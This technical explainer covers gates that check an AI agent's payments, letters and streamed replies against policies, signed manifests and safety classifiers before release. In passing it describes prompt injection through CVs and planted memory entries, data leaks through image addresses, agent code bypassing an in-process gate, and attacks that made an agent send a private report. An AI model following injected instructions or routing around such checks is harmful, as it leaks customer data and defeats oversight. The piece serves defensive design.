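# Checking an AI Agent's Output Against Signed Manifests and Policies Before Delivery

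## What a pre-delivery gate is and what it checks against

A pre-delivery gate is a program that checks what an AI agent proposes to send, write or do before it takes effect. The gate compares each output with a policy, which is a set of rules for which outputs are allowed, and then releases the output, changes it, holds it for a person to review or rejects it. Gates matter most where an agent pays money, edits customer records or publishes documents, because these outputs soon pass the release boundary, the point after which nobody can recall them.

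### What an agent outputs

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) defines AI agents as systems that combine ordinary software with AI models. A large language model plans the work and chooses each step, a memory stores earlier results, and tools connect the agent to its surroundings. Retrieval tools collect information, for example by searching or reading a file, while execution tools make changes by writing files, sending emails or running commands.

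When a model uses a tool, it emits a structured request, known as a tool call, containing the tool's name and arguments. Other code carries out the operation and returns the result to the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, and OpenAI's *Function calling* both describe this process. A gate can stop a payment between the request and its execution, while the payment exists only as data. Some tools don't give the developer this opportunity. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and these have usually finished before the developer's application receives the response.

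A hypothetical insurer uses an agent to settle household claims. For each claim, the agent produces a decision consisting of a letter to the customer, a calculation sheet and a payment instruction. The insurer has four rules.

| Rule | Condition | What the gate has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Payment limit | The payment is at most $5,000, or a valid approval accompanies it | Payment instruction, approval |
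| Policy clauses | Every clause in the letter is on the approved list | Letter, list of clauses |
| Customer data | No part contains another customer's data | All three parts, customer records |
| Same sum | Letter, sheet and payment instruction state one amount | All three parts |

### Why instructions in a prompt enforce nothing

The insurer could put these rules in the prompt, the text the model receives along with its task. This is common practice. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a system that turns written policies into gates, describes how developers show the model the policy and rely on its reasoning for compliance.

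The weakness arises because a language model receives the insurer's rules, the customer's email and the plumber's invoice as one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that the model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, and doesn't inherently distinguish instructions from data. Text hidden in a job applicant's CV can therefore act as an instruction to the system that scores it, which is called prompt injection. Developers solved a similar problem in databases by separating commands from data. David C doubts that language models will ever have as complete a fix, and advises designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

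Rules in a prompt also fail when nobody is attacking. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested a customer-service agent on 50 simulated airline tasks, five times each. The agent had the airline's policy in writing, but the booking tools executed any well-formed call, including cancellations that the policy forbade. With GPT-4o mini, a small, now old model, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. Adding four small gates in front of the tools raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with new random seeds gave almost the same gain.

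Without gates, stronger models do better than weaker ones but still break some policies. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 61.2% of runs without the gates and 71.6% with them. Reddy and colleagues call this result suggestive because they did not repeat it. At least one gate fired in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 runs, but that probably overstates the number of violations, because in tests with the smaller model one of the four gates was right only 5% of the times it fired. Nearly all of the smaller model's gain came from another gate, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation and was right all 161 times it fired.

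Sometimes the model lacks the facts it needs to apply a rule. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding the organisation's rules to the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 286 to 122 out of 300. The experiment deliberately withheld the facts needed to apply those rules, so the remaining violations show that a gate needs its own access to the facts. They don't measure how often the model disobeys. The gate in *NOMOS* judges each call on facts established by real tool results and the user's messages, and ignores the model's claims.

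### One output, stage by stage

Suppose the insurer's agent decides to pay $4,200 for damage from a burst pipe. To propose this decision, it produces two files, the letter and the sheet, and a tool call for the payment with an amount, an account and a claim number.

The application holds all three, so it does not post a letter or contact a bank. Besides allowing time for the check, waiting can reveal what an action would do. *Kairos* (2026), a monitor at the edge of the isolated environment where an agent runs, can postpone a decision until an action's consequences are visible but nothing is yet irreversible. A person can also step in at that point.

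Next the gate checks the held parts. Each rule is a predicate, a condition that is either true or false for a given output. Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". The gate needs the database because some rules cannot be checked from the output alone. For example, the letter does not show whether a policy number in it belongs to another customer. Comparing a number with a limit is a deterministic check, in which ordinary code always gives the same answer for the same input. Recognising that a paragraph describes another customer's illness may take a model-based check, by a classifier or a language model, which can err and can vary from one run to the next.

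Then the gate decides. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), which deals with signed descriptions of tool calls, writes the decision as a conjunction:

C(M) = r₁(M) ∧ r₂(M) ∧ … ∧ rₖ(M)

Here M is the description of the proposed call, each r is one rule, and C is true only if every rule is true. The insurer has four rules, so k is 4. If the payment instruction listed $4,700 while the letter and the sheet listed $4,200, the amount would still be under the limit, but the rule about equal sums would be false, so C would be false.

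The gate releases the letter, the sheet and the payment if C is true, and otherwise refuses them, ideally with a reason. Reddy and colleagues' gates stop at the first broken rule and replace the tool's result with a structured reason, which the agent can use to try again. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026), a proposal for outputs made of several files, requires a gate to keep checking the remaining independent rules so that one refusal lists every fault.

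A check can also crash or return no result. The gate fails closed if it then blocks the output, and fails open if it releases it. Reddy and colleagues let their gates fail open to avoid extra false blocks (acceptable outputs that are refused), but this risks missed violations (forbidden outputs that are released). That risk may be tolerable in a simulated airline, but it is much harder to defend for an insurer's payments.

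Finally the gate writes a receipt, a signed record of what it decided, under which rules and about which bytes.

### Digests, signatures and manifests

A gate identifies those bytes by computing a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. SHA-256, a widely used method, reduces a file of any length to 256 bits. A digest depends only on the exact bytes, so data with the same meaning can have different digests. One program may write a payment as `{"amount":4200,"currency":"USD"}` and another as `{"currency": "USD", "amount": 4200}`. Their digests differ because the order and spacing differ. Programs that exchange digests therefore need a canonical form, one agreed way of writing data as bytes. *Beyond Object Validation* requires each manifest to state both its canonical form and its digest method, since a recipient cannot repeat the calculation without them.

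A signature is a value computed from bytes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes.

A manifest is a signed list, and there are two kinds. A rule manifest is a fixed list of what an output must, may or must not contain. The insurer's claims department would write its four rules into one and sign it before the agent starts work. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the list from the user's request, pairing a verbatim quotation with a checkable predicate for each requirement. Ordinary code then signs the list with a key that no model can access.

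A content manifest is a signed description of a finished output. It lists the output's parts with their digests, and sometimes the relations between them. In the burst pipe example, it would hold three digests and a statement that all three parts give the sum as $4,200. The gate checks the output against the rule manifest, while the content manifest records what the gate checked, so replacing the letter afterwards would create a mismatch.

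### Who made it, has it changed, is it allowed

A valid signature shows who signed something and that it has not been changed since, but not whether it is allowed.

Software publishers sign the programs they distribute, and their experience shows that a valid signature does not guarantee safe code. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, explains that a signature shows who controlled the code at the time of signing and that nobody has modified it since. It also lists the signing of unauthorised or malicious code among the threats to a code-signing system. This happened in the SolarWinds compromise of 2020. According to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, intruders inserted a malicious file into the company's software process, and the file was then signed with SolarWinds' legitimate certificate.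 Customers who verified the signature correctly confirmed the file's origin and integrity, but this check could not reveal that the file was malicious.

The insurer faces the same gap. Its agent could sign a letter that cites a withdrawn policy clause, and the letter would arrive intact with a valid signature. Only comparing the letter with the list of approved clauses would reveal the fault. The rule manifest has the same problem, because its signature proves that the claims department issued the $5,000 limit but not that the limit is sensible. Chen and colleagues make the related point that signatures may protect a list of requirements that was already incomplete when somebody signed it.

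Origin still matters, especially for approvals. An $8,000 payment needs an attestation, which is a signed statement by a named party that a stated fact was checked. Here, the attestation must state that a claims manager reviewed the amount. If the agent could produce that statement itself, it could bypass the payment limit. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about what agents may do, therefore lets the agent propose calls but not issue approvals or change the policy.

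### From the reference monitor to agents

The idea of a small, separate checker is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how users with different security clearances could safely share one computer when some of them might be malicious. The report recommended a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

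- It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise its verdicts mean nothing.
- It must always be invoked. Any program that can skip it becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson assessed GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, against this standard. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but not while the operating system was working on that program's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could not count as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse. A language model used as the only checker falls much further short of the size requirement.

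Admission control in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines, is a closer ancestor of the content check than the reference monitor, which decides who may use what. An admission controller examines a proposed change after the system has identified the requester and checked their permissions, but before the cluster stores the change. It sees more than the permission check does. Kubernetes' *Extensible Admission Is Beta* (2018) notes that it receives the complete body of most requests. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* gives the example rule `object.spec.replicas <= 5`, which limits a program to five running copies. Even a fully authorised administrator who asks for six gets a refusal that quotes the failed condition, although an operator can set such a rule to only warn or log instead.

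Agent developers have adopted this pattern. *ConfGuard* (2026), which presents a monitor for agents that plan machinery maintenance, describes a deterministic policy outside the model as the dominant defence. Many systems that use such a policy judge a tool call by where its values came from and which tool may receive them. *ConfGuard* checks whether the values are physically plausible for the machine. It can run alongside a monitor that checks the source and destination of values, because the two catch different calls. The insurer's rule about equal sums also checks the values themselves.

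Anderson's requirements also apply to agents, and the hardest to meet may be that the check always runs. *Agenra* gives formal results for its monitor, but these assume that every relevant message, file write, delegated task and protected reply passes through a point that the monitor covers. The developer who installs the monitor has to ensure that they do.

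## Finding every exit, and checking text that is streamed

A gate protects only the routes that pass through it, so a developer needs to know every route by which an agent's output can take effect. These routes are the agent's exits, and the on-screen reply is only one of them.

### Listing the exits

*A Compromised AI Server Must Not Become a Map of the Enterprise* (Das, 2026) defines release broadly, as the point where output first becomes usable or effective outside the agent. The document is one inventor's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force as work in progress, and is not a standard. Under its definition, showing text on a screen or storing it where another program can read it counts as release. A search request also counts, as does a prompt to another company's model, because both send information out, even though developers may think of them as ways to get information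 in.

A developer can build the list in four steps:

1. Write down every tool the agent can call, including tools that only read.
2. Write down every place where the agent's text arrives without a tool call, such as the reply, stored memory and logs.
3. For each entry, find the code that makes the output take effect and the moment after which nobody can recall it.
4. Look for ways around that code. A bank password in the agent's environment is one, and so is a general tool that runs commands, since a command can write files or contact other machines.

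The list needs another look whenever someone adds a tool. For the insurer it might start like this:

| Exit | Example | Release boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Final reply | Answer to a customer in a chat window | The text appears on the screen |
| Tool call | Payment instruction | The bank accepts it |
| File | Letter and calculation sheet in a shared folder | Another person or program can open them |
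| Message to another agent | Request to an agent that books plumbers | The other agent receives it |
| Memory | Note about the customer for later claims | A later session can read it |
| Log | Debugging record containing the whole claim | The logging service stores it |
| Link or image | Picture in a chat reply | The customer's program requests the address |

The last three are easy to overlook. Kim and colleagues include logging among the ways an agent can leak personal data. Das requires a separate check for memory, because an attacker could plant an instruction there that influences a later session. Images can leak data because many chat programs automatically fetch them from whatever server the reply specifies, and the image address can itself contain customer data. The gate therefore has to check addresses as well as visible words, or the chat program has to stop fetching images.

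Suppose the insurer puts a gate only on the letter, because that is what customers read. In the burst pipe case, the letter offers $4,200 and cites approved clauses, so it passes. But the payment instruction has an extra zero, and the bank pays $42,000 because no gate checked the instruction. With only the letter, the gate can check just one of the insurer's four rules, the one about policy clauses.

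A separate gate on payments would stop the $42,000 payment, which is over the limit, but would still release the mismatched $4,700 payment from the earlier example. To catch that error, the insurer has to hold all three parts until a single check has compared them.

### Where to put the gate

The simplest place to run the check is the agent's own process, where a developer can wrap each tool in a function that checks the call first. This function can read the tool's arguments, the conversation and the database. However, it shares a process with the agent, so if the agent can run code there, that code may be able to contact the bank directly. Das similarly criticises output filters because they run on the same host that already holds the readable data.

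A proxy is a separate program that passes the agent's requests on to other systems. It is harder to bypass, provided that only the proxy holds the bank credentials and the network blocks every other route. But it receives only what the agent sends through it, so it misses a file on the local disk or a note in the agent's memory. It may also receive the letter and the payment minutes apart, and need a shared identifier, such as a claim number, to match them.

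The receiving system can also run the check, as Kubernetes does when it examines a change before storing it. A payment service can enforce the $5,000 limit for every caller, including an agent that nobody put on the list. But the receiving system gets only its own part of the output, so the payment service can't compare the payment with the letter. An outside bank may also not be willing to run the insurer's rules.

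Das's design combines these strengths. A separate stage verifies the output and issues a single-use permission for it, which the agent never holds. The mail gateway, file store or tool dispatcher refuses anything that arrives without one. The insurer could likewise compare the three parts in a separate service and have its payment system accept only instructions that service has approved.

### Text that leaves before it is finished

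Language models write one token at a time, and chat applications commonly display the text as it arrives. A streamed reply has no single release boundary, because each chunk (a piece the application sends) is released separately, when it reaches the screen. Even an accurate check is too late if it recognises a forbidden phrase only after the application has sent the chunk that completes it.

The insurer can avoid the problem for most of its outputs by not streaming them. Customers don't watch the letter being written, and the payment instruction is useless until it is complete. The insurer has a reason to stream only in the chat window, where the agent answers customers' questions.

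Even there, the insurer could hold the reply until it is complete, which gives the checker the most context. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents two kinds of safety classifier, one for complete texts and one, Qwen3Guard-Stream, for text that is still arriving. On English replies, the largest complete-text version averaged an F1 score of 83.9, and the largest streaming version averaged 81.1. F1 falls with both missed violations and false blocks, and reaches 100 when there are none. But the customer sees nothing while the reply is held, which takes four seconds for a reply of 160 tokens at 40 tokens per second.

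**Holding sentences.** *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the wait to about one sentence. It collects tokens in a hidden buffer until a sentence ends. A classifier then judges the customer's question together with the reply so far, and the application displays the sentence only if it passes. Meanwhile, the model writes the next sentence into the buffer.

This overlap removes most of the delay. The average reply in their test had 16 chunks of about ten tokens, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the model paused for every check, the reply would take 576 milliseconds longer. With the overlap, it takes 36 milliseconds longer at speeds up to 160 tokens per second, because each check finishes before the next sentence does and only the last check adds time. These figures come from replaying stored replies in a simulation, not from a live service. The customer also waits at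 the start for the first sentence and its check.

Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe replies within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. Customers could still see unsafe text in some of the replies flagged within two sentences, because a harmful first sentence is already on the screen if the classifier reacts only to the second. The false positive rate ranged from 4.49% on one test set to 15.20% on another.

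Qwen3Guard-Stream labels each new token as safe, controversial or unsafe in light of the text before it. It flags a reply only after two suspicious tokens in a row, so that a single stray label doesn't trigger it. An application therefore has to hold back at least one token, or it will display the first of the two before the reply is flagged.

Zhao and colleagues tested the timing of the classifier's flags on 813 unsafe replies in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. In about 86% of them, the classifier first raised a flag within that sentence. Replies that included the model's reasoning were harder, and the classifier flagged about 66.8% of those within 128 tokens.

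In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) ran the largest version on the same 813 replies. It raised a flag by the end of the marked sentence in 89.9% of cases, flagged 2.2% later and missed 7.9%. Their own classifier, StreamGuard, flagged 92.6% on time and missed 4.9%. The classifiers they timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less than the language models in the comparison needed for one token, so delay was not the obstacle for either kind of model. But these results count a flag at the end of the marked sentence as on time, and by then an application that streams every token has displayed nearly all of that sentence.

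Flags can also come too early. In *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked the token where unsafe content began in each of 300 replies, and Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to intervene before that point. *NExT-Guard*, which presents a competing system, attributes the early flags to a reaction to keywords. Kavumba and colleagues, however, intend StreamGuard to act early. They trained it on samples of how a partial reply might continue, to estimate how harmful the rest is likely to be. This can keep harmful text off the screen, but it also means refusing a reply for something it does not yet contain. An insurer that has to explain its refusals may find that hard to defend.

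Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026), one of the newest systems, uses a small classifier instead of a second language model. The classifier works from the internal values of the model writing the reply, so it needs access to them. With the largest model tested, *PGuard* reduced output speed by at most 2.26%. Of the unsafe replies it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. On ordinary harmless conversations, it wrongly flagged 2.3% to 2.8% of replies, compared with 1.03% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. *PGuard* delivers its scores along with the tokens, so the application still has to hold the text back itself.

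Published error rates are a poor guide to how a particular gate will perform. XSTest is a collection of harmless material that resembles dangerous requests. The largest Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly blocked 0.76% of its safe replies in *PGuard*, 3.80% in Yu and colleagues' test and 4.6% in Kavumba and colleagues' test. The settings and samples probably differed, but a developer can't tell which figure to expect and has to measure the rate on the application's own text.

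### Exact patterns that arrive in pieces

Some rules forbid particular words or formats, which ordinary code can find exactly without a learned model. Streaming makes this harder because a check on each chunk alone misses a word split between two chunks. A check that also includes a fixed number of earlier characters can still miss a pattern that allows any amount of text between its beginning and end. Searching the whole reply again after every chunk works, but the computation grows quickly with the reply's length.

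In *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (August 2026), Frost instead records every partial match. The method draws on older automata theory about monitors that stop a program before its next action. Its policy is an ordered list of rules, each with two patterns, and a reply breaks a rule once both patterns have appeared anywhere in the reply. If one chunk completes several rules, the block is attributed to whichever comes first on the list.

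For each chunk, the monitor updates its record and checks the rules before the application sends anything. If no rule is complete, the application sends the chunk. Otherwise, it withholds the chunk and ends the stream.

Whole words cause a difficulty. If the text so far ends in "color", the word may be finished, or the next letter may turn it into "colors". Frost calls a match provisional if it depends on the text ending there, and stable if no later text can undo it. In Frost's example, a rule forbids the whole words "color" and "shape" in the same reply:

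| Step | New chunk | "color" | "shape" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "color" | Provisional match | No match | Release |
| 2 | "s" and a space | No match | No match | Release |
| 3 | "color" and a space | Stable match | No match | Release |
| 4 | "shape" | Stable match | Provisional match | Withhold |

At step 1, "color" matches only because nothing follows it. The "s" at step 2 cancels the match, so a monitor that had permanently recorded the match would now be wrong. At step 3, a space follows the word, so the match becomes stable. At step 4, "shape" completes the rule, and the application withholds the chunk, even though an "s" might have followed.

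Frost proves that the monitor makes the same decision at each chunk, up to and including the first block, as a program that searches the entire text again. This equivalence theorem holds for every policy in the permitted pattern language, every text and every way of cutting the text into chunks. The proof first shows, character by character, that the record contains exactly the partial matches a fresh search would find. Both programs therefore find the same patterns, and since they apply the rules in the same order, they withhold the same chunk.

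The theorem compares two programs that receive the same chunks, so the result can still depend on where the text is cut, although Frost writes that how an upstream system divides the text becomes irrelevant to the decision. If "shapes" arrives whole at step 4, the monitor releases it, but if it arrives as "shape" and then "s", the monitor blocks "shape". An application could avoid this false block by holding the last word until the next character arrives.

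Frost also tested the software itself, in two programming languages. The tests covered 101,653 cases with the policy in actual use and 100,345 with a public substitute. Each case was a text cut up in a particular way, and some texts were cut at every possible position. The two versions always agreed with each other and with the full search. Frost founded the company whose product uses the method, and reports no independent reproduction.

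Which method is faster depends on the chunk size. For a text of 16,384 characters in chunks of 64, the monitor took 30.2 milliseconds and repeated searching with Python's standard pattern matcher took 96.6. With chunks of 512 characters, the monitor took 29.4 milliseconds and repeated searching took 12.4. The standard matcher is faster per character, and with the larger chunks it has to start again only 32 times instead of 256. All these times come from one machine, and they are small compared with the time a model needs to write such a text. An application that already sends long chunks could use repeated searching instead of the monitor.

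Withholding the last chunk leaves the earlier ones on the screen. That may be harmless for a forbidden pair of words, but if the pattern is an account number and the chunks are short, the customer will already have seen most of the digits. For such patterns, the buffer needs to be at least as long as the whole pattern.

Frost shows only that the software conforms to a narrow pattern policy, so the text it releases may still be unsafe. Suppose the insurer forbids "guaranteed" and "payout" in the same reply, to stop its agent from promising money. The monitor would block "a payout is not guaranteed", which is accurate, and release "we will certainly pay you", which is a promise. A learned checker might judge both sentences correctly, but it gives no guarantee for any particular phrase. The insurer could run both checks on each sentence in the buffer and release only what passes both. That would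 catch more violations, but a false block by either check would stop the reply.

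## Writing rules that can be decided before delivery

A gate can enforce a rule only if a program can decide, before release, whether the output satisfies it. How hard the check is depends on what information it requires.

### Sorting rules by what they need

| What the rule concerns | Example | What decides it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The claim number has eight digits | Code | Passes a well-formed number that belongs to no claim |
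| Membership in an approved list | Every clause in the letter is on the list | Code | Uses an outdated list or overlooks a paraphrased clause |
| Arithmetic and relations between fields | Letter, sheet and payment state one amount | Code, or a logic solver where many rules interact | Compares the wrong fields or differently rounded sums |
| Current database state | The claim is still open | Code that can query the database | The record changes between the check and the release |
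| History of the run | The agent has not already paid this claim | Code that records earlier calls | Misses a payment made by another route |
| Meaning | The letter does not describe another customer's illness | A classifier for a narrow, stable category, a language model for broader ones | Misses unfamiliar wording or blocks harmless text |

Code can deterministically check every kind of rule except rules about meaning. When a deterministic check is wrong, a developer can reproduce the error, fix it and test the fix. This makes it worth rewriting a rule so that code can decide it.

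Changing the agent's output often makes a rule easier to decide before delivery. If the insurer's letter mentions policy clauses only in prose, code will miss a phrase like "the part of your policy about frozen pipes". The insurer could instead have the agent return clause numbers and let code insert the approved wording. Code can then check the numbers exactly, and a model-based check only has to look for stray references in the remaining text.

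### The insurer's rules as predicates

With structured fields, the insurer's four rules become short expressions:

```
payment_limit:   payment.amount <= 5000 or valid_approval(payment)
policy_clauses:  all(c in approved_clauses for c in letter.clauses)
customer_data:   all(owner(x) == claim.customer for x in identifiers(output))
same_sum:        letter.amount == sheet.amount == payment.amount
```

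Much of the checking happens inside the functions. `valid_approval` has to confirm that a claims manager signed the approval, that it names this claim and this amount, and that nobody has used it before. The last rule works only if all three amounts use the same currency and unit, such as whole cents.

The predicate for customer data covers less than the prose rule. It finds policy numbers, account numbers and email addresses, and looks up the owner of each. A description of another customer's illness may contain none of these, so the insurer still needs the model-based check and should release the output only if both checks pass.

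Other rules can't be checked this way at all. Suppose the insurer adds "the letter must not mislead the customer". A letter can mislead even though every sentence in it is true, for example by offering $4,200 for the burst pipe without mentioning that the policy also covers the ruined floor. Whether this misleads depends on what the customer already knows and is likely to conclude, and no field contains this.

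The insurer can still write predicates that catch some misleading letters. For example, the letter must give a decision on every item the customer claimed for, and it must state the deadline for an appeal. A letter that fails either test is probably misleading, but a letter that passes both may still mislead in some other way. A language model or a person must judge whether it does, and the insurer shouldn't claim that the two predicates guarantee its letters don't mislead.

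### AgentSpec: trigger, check, enforce

A developer could write these predicates directly into the application. A policy language keeps them separate, so that people can read and change the rules without touching the agent. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a language in which each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response to enforce. The insurer's payment limit might look like this:

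```
rule @payment_limit
trigger SendPayment
check
    amount_over_5000
    !has_valid_approval
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The conditions describe a violation, so together they are the negation of the predicate above. If the amount is over the limit and there is no valid approval, the agent pauses until a person decides. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action or ask the model to reconsider. Somebody still has to write a Python function for each condition, and the rule is only as reliable as those functions.

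Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The reported detection rate of over 90% fits these counts if one leaves out two categories whose programs did not contain the fault in question. On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, so about one in six interruptions was unnecessary.

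In a test with a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every dangerous task in ten hazard categories, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Evaluating the conditions took one to three milliseconds, while runs took 10 to 25 seconds on average. The results show that the language can express such rules, but the researchers wrote them from descriptions of the same kinds of risk that they tested, so the test doesn't show that a developer would foresee those risks.

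The researchers also had OpenAI's o1, now an old model, write rules from a tenth of the examples. Its rules stopped 87.26% of the risky programs in the remaining cases. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the configuration files named in the examples. Others were too broad. Given the requirement "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", the model banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. A more precise requirement might have prevented that.

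### Rules that depend on earlier steps

The same action can be acceptable at one moment and forbidden later. In an example from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent is allowed to upload a status report to an outside website. The agent uploads the report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and then issues the same upload command again. A rule that examines only the command must allow both uploads or block both.

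Tether solves this by labelling each file as public or sensitive and passing the label on whenever the agent copies the content. It then allows the first upload and blocks the second. To find out what a command does, Tether runs it in a disposable copy of the file system and holds its network requests. It keeps the changes and sends the requests only if the policy permits them.

With one policy for all tasks, Tether blocked every harmful run within its scope on two sets of coding tasks. It also blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one set and 5.0% on the other. Its scope excludes runs involving programs it cannot trace, such as background services, and attacks that do harm only through the meaning of what the agent writes, such as a misleading letter.

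*Agenra* adds permissions that an agent can use up. In its main example, an agent may send Alice one email containing the public fields of a private report. The policy requires that a designated program produced the text by selecting the approved fields, and that the address matches the result of a designated directory lookup. A failed attempt still uses up the permission, so the agent can't send a second copy if the first email was in fact sent.

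Permissions of this kind make a policy hard to change. Suppose the policy lists one permission for the insurer's agent to pay the plumber, then one to pay the customer, and the monitor always uses the first permission that fits. Someone widens the plumber's permission to cover either person. If the agent then pays the customer first, that payment uses up the widened permission, and the agent can no longer pay the plumber, but it can pay the customer a second time. The change has broken a legitimate task and allowed a forbidden one, although it only widened a permission.

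*Agenra* includes a checker that tries to prove that a new policy still allows every sequence of calls the old one allowed. On 51 policy changes that the researchers wrote themselves, it certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that broke some. A certified policy can still be unsafe. For example, raising Alice's limit to two emails preserves every old sequence but also allows a second email.

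The monitor's core is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs about a program. The proofs cover how the core applies a policy, but not the Python code that translates the policy and runs the tools. Whole tasks of three to five calls took a median of 1.27 to 3.04 milliseconds, including the time spent running the tools.

They also can't supply a rule the policy lacks. The example policy required the text for Alice to come from the field-selecting program but did not restrict what the agent fed into that program, so an attacker's text could pass through it and use up the permission. The researchers closed this gap by adding a rule about the program's input.

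In trials with an earlier version of the policy, attacks made an unguarded Qwen-based agent send the private report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra reduced this to none, and so did a guard the researchers wrote by hand. For a single fixed task, a few lines of ordinary code may be enough. A policy language is more useful when the rules change often and somebody has to check what each change does.

### Translating written policies into logic

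Most organisations already have their rules in prose. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon's cloud business AWS that translates such documents into logic and tests a chatbot's answers against them. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the document into passages and translates each into variables and logical rules.
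2. People who know the policy can review these rules, test them on sample questions and correct them.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion.
4. A logic solver, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together, compares the translations and tests the conclusion against the rules.

A solver is useful here because it can reason about unstated facts. In An and colleagues' example, a park charges $50, with reductions for seniors and for the low season. Visitors can also buy credits at a discount, but using them lowers the maximum senior discount. A senior with $35.40 asks about visiting in the low season, and a chatbot replies that this isn't enough.

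The solver found that the visitor can buy 15 credits for $9 and pay the rest in cash, for a total of about $35.34 with tax. The chatbot's reply looks correct if only the price without credits, $35.75, is considered. Two of Anthropic's models at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, accepted the reply.

If M stands for the policy's rules, P for the premises and C for the conclusion, the solver can return four verdicts:

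- Valid: C must be true whenever M and P are true.
- Invalid: C must be false whenever M and P are true.
- Satisfiable: C may be true or false, as in the park example.
- Impossible: P contradicts M.

Three other results mean that the service could not reach a logical verdict because the text was too complex, it did not fit the policy's variables, or the three models translated it differently.

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy" in its June 2026 announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*. The closest figure in the paper is a "soundness" of 99.4%, the share of all decisions that were not wrongful approvals. Of 1,689 decisions on answers about written policies, 10 were wrongful approvals. A checker that rejected everything would score 100% on this measure.

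The service rejected most answers. It approved only 169 of 1,131 correct ones, a recall of 14.9%, and classified 42.4% of all answers correctly. Of the 179 answers it approved, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. A language model acting as judge, with three votes that had to agree, approved 32.4% of the correct answers but also approved 30 wrong ones. An insurer that can have a person review held letters may prefer the service, but one that needs most letters to go out automatically would find it hard to use.

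Nobody had reviewed the translated rules in that test. In a separate case study of an airline's refund policy, several hours of human correction reduced wrongful approvals from 2 to 0 on 62 test cases and raised recall from 25% to 45.5%. Only about a third of the cases were kept out of the correction process, so the gain may be smaller on new questions.

A language model can use the solver's explanations to revise rejected answers. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers that the service judged valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision. A check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is acceptable for a letter but slow for a chat.

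The airline policy shows where translation goes wrong. It begins by denying refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions much later, including passengers whom the airline refused to board. The translation turned both passages into unconditional rules, which contradicted each other when such a passenger asked for a refund. Another sentence offers refunds after a five-hour delay but doesn't specify whether passengers who flew anyway are eligible. Translation can't settle that, so someone at the airline has to decide. Tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions also cause errors.

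A policy can also lack a variable for the fact that matters. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim an extension. The service may judge the claim valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. The service only reports its findings, so the application has to block the output itself.

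Other research suggests that translation remains a weak point, at least for small models. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on a set of logic problems. Between 4% and 43% of first attempts were logically equivalent to the correct formula. Extra training raised one model from 16% to 44%. When a model translated the same text several times, the most common meaning was more often correct than a randomly chosen attempt.

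Automatic checks catch some of the remaining errors. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) pairs a language model that drafts rules with ordinary code that rejects faulty syntax, contradictions and rules with no effect. A second model checks whether the draft matches the original meaning. The code can't detect a change in meaning, such as a limit of $50,000 instead of $5,000, because the rule is still consistent.

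A model's plain-English explanation of the finished rules is not a safe substitute for reading them. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) found that models explained formal policies well, but when they rebuilt a policy from their own explanation, the result frequently differed from the original. The AWS service produces its plain-English version from fixed templates so that reviewers don't depend on a model's paraphrase.

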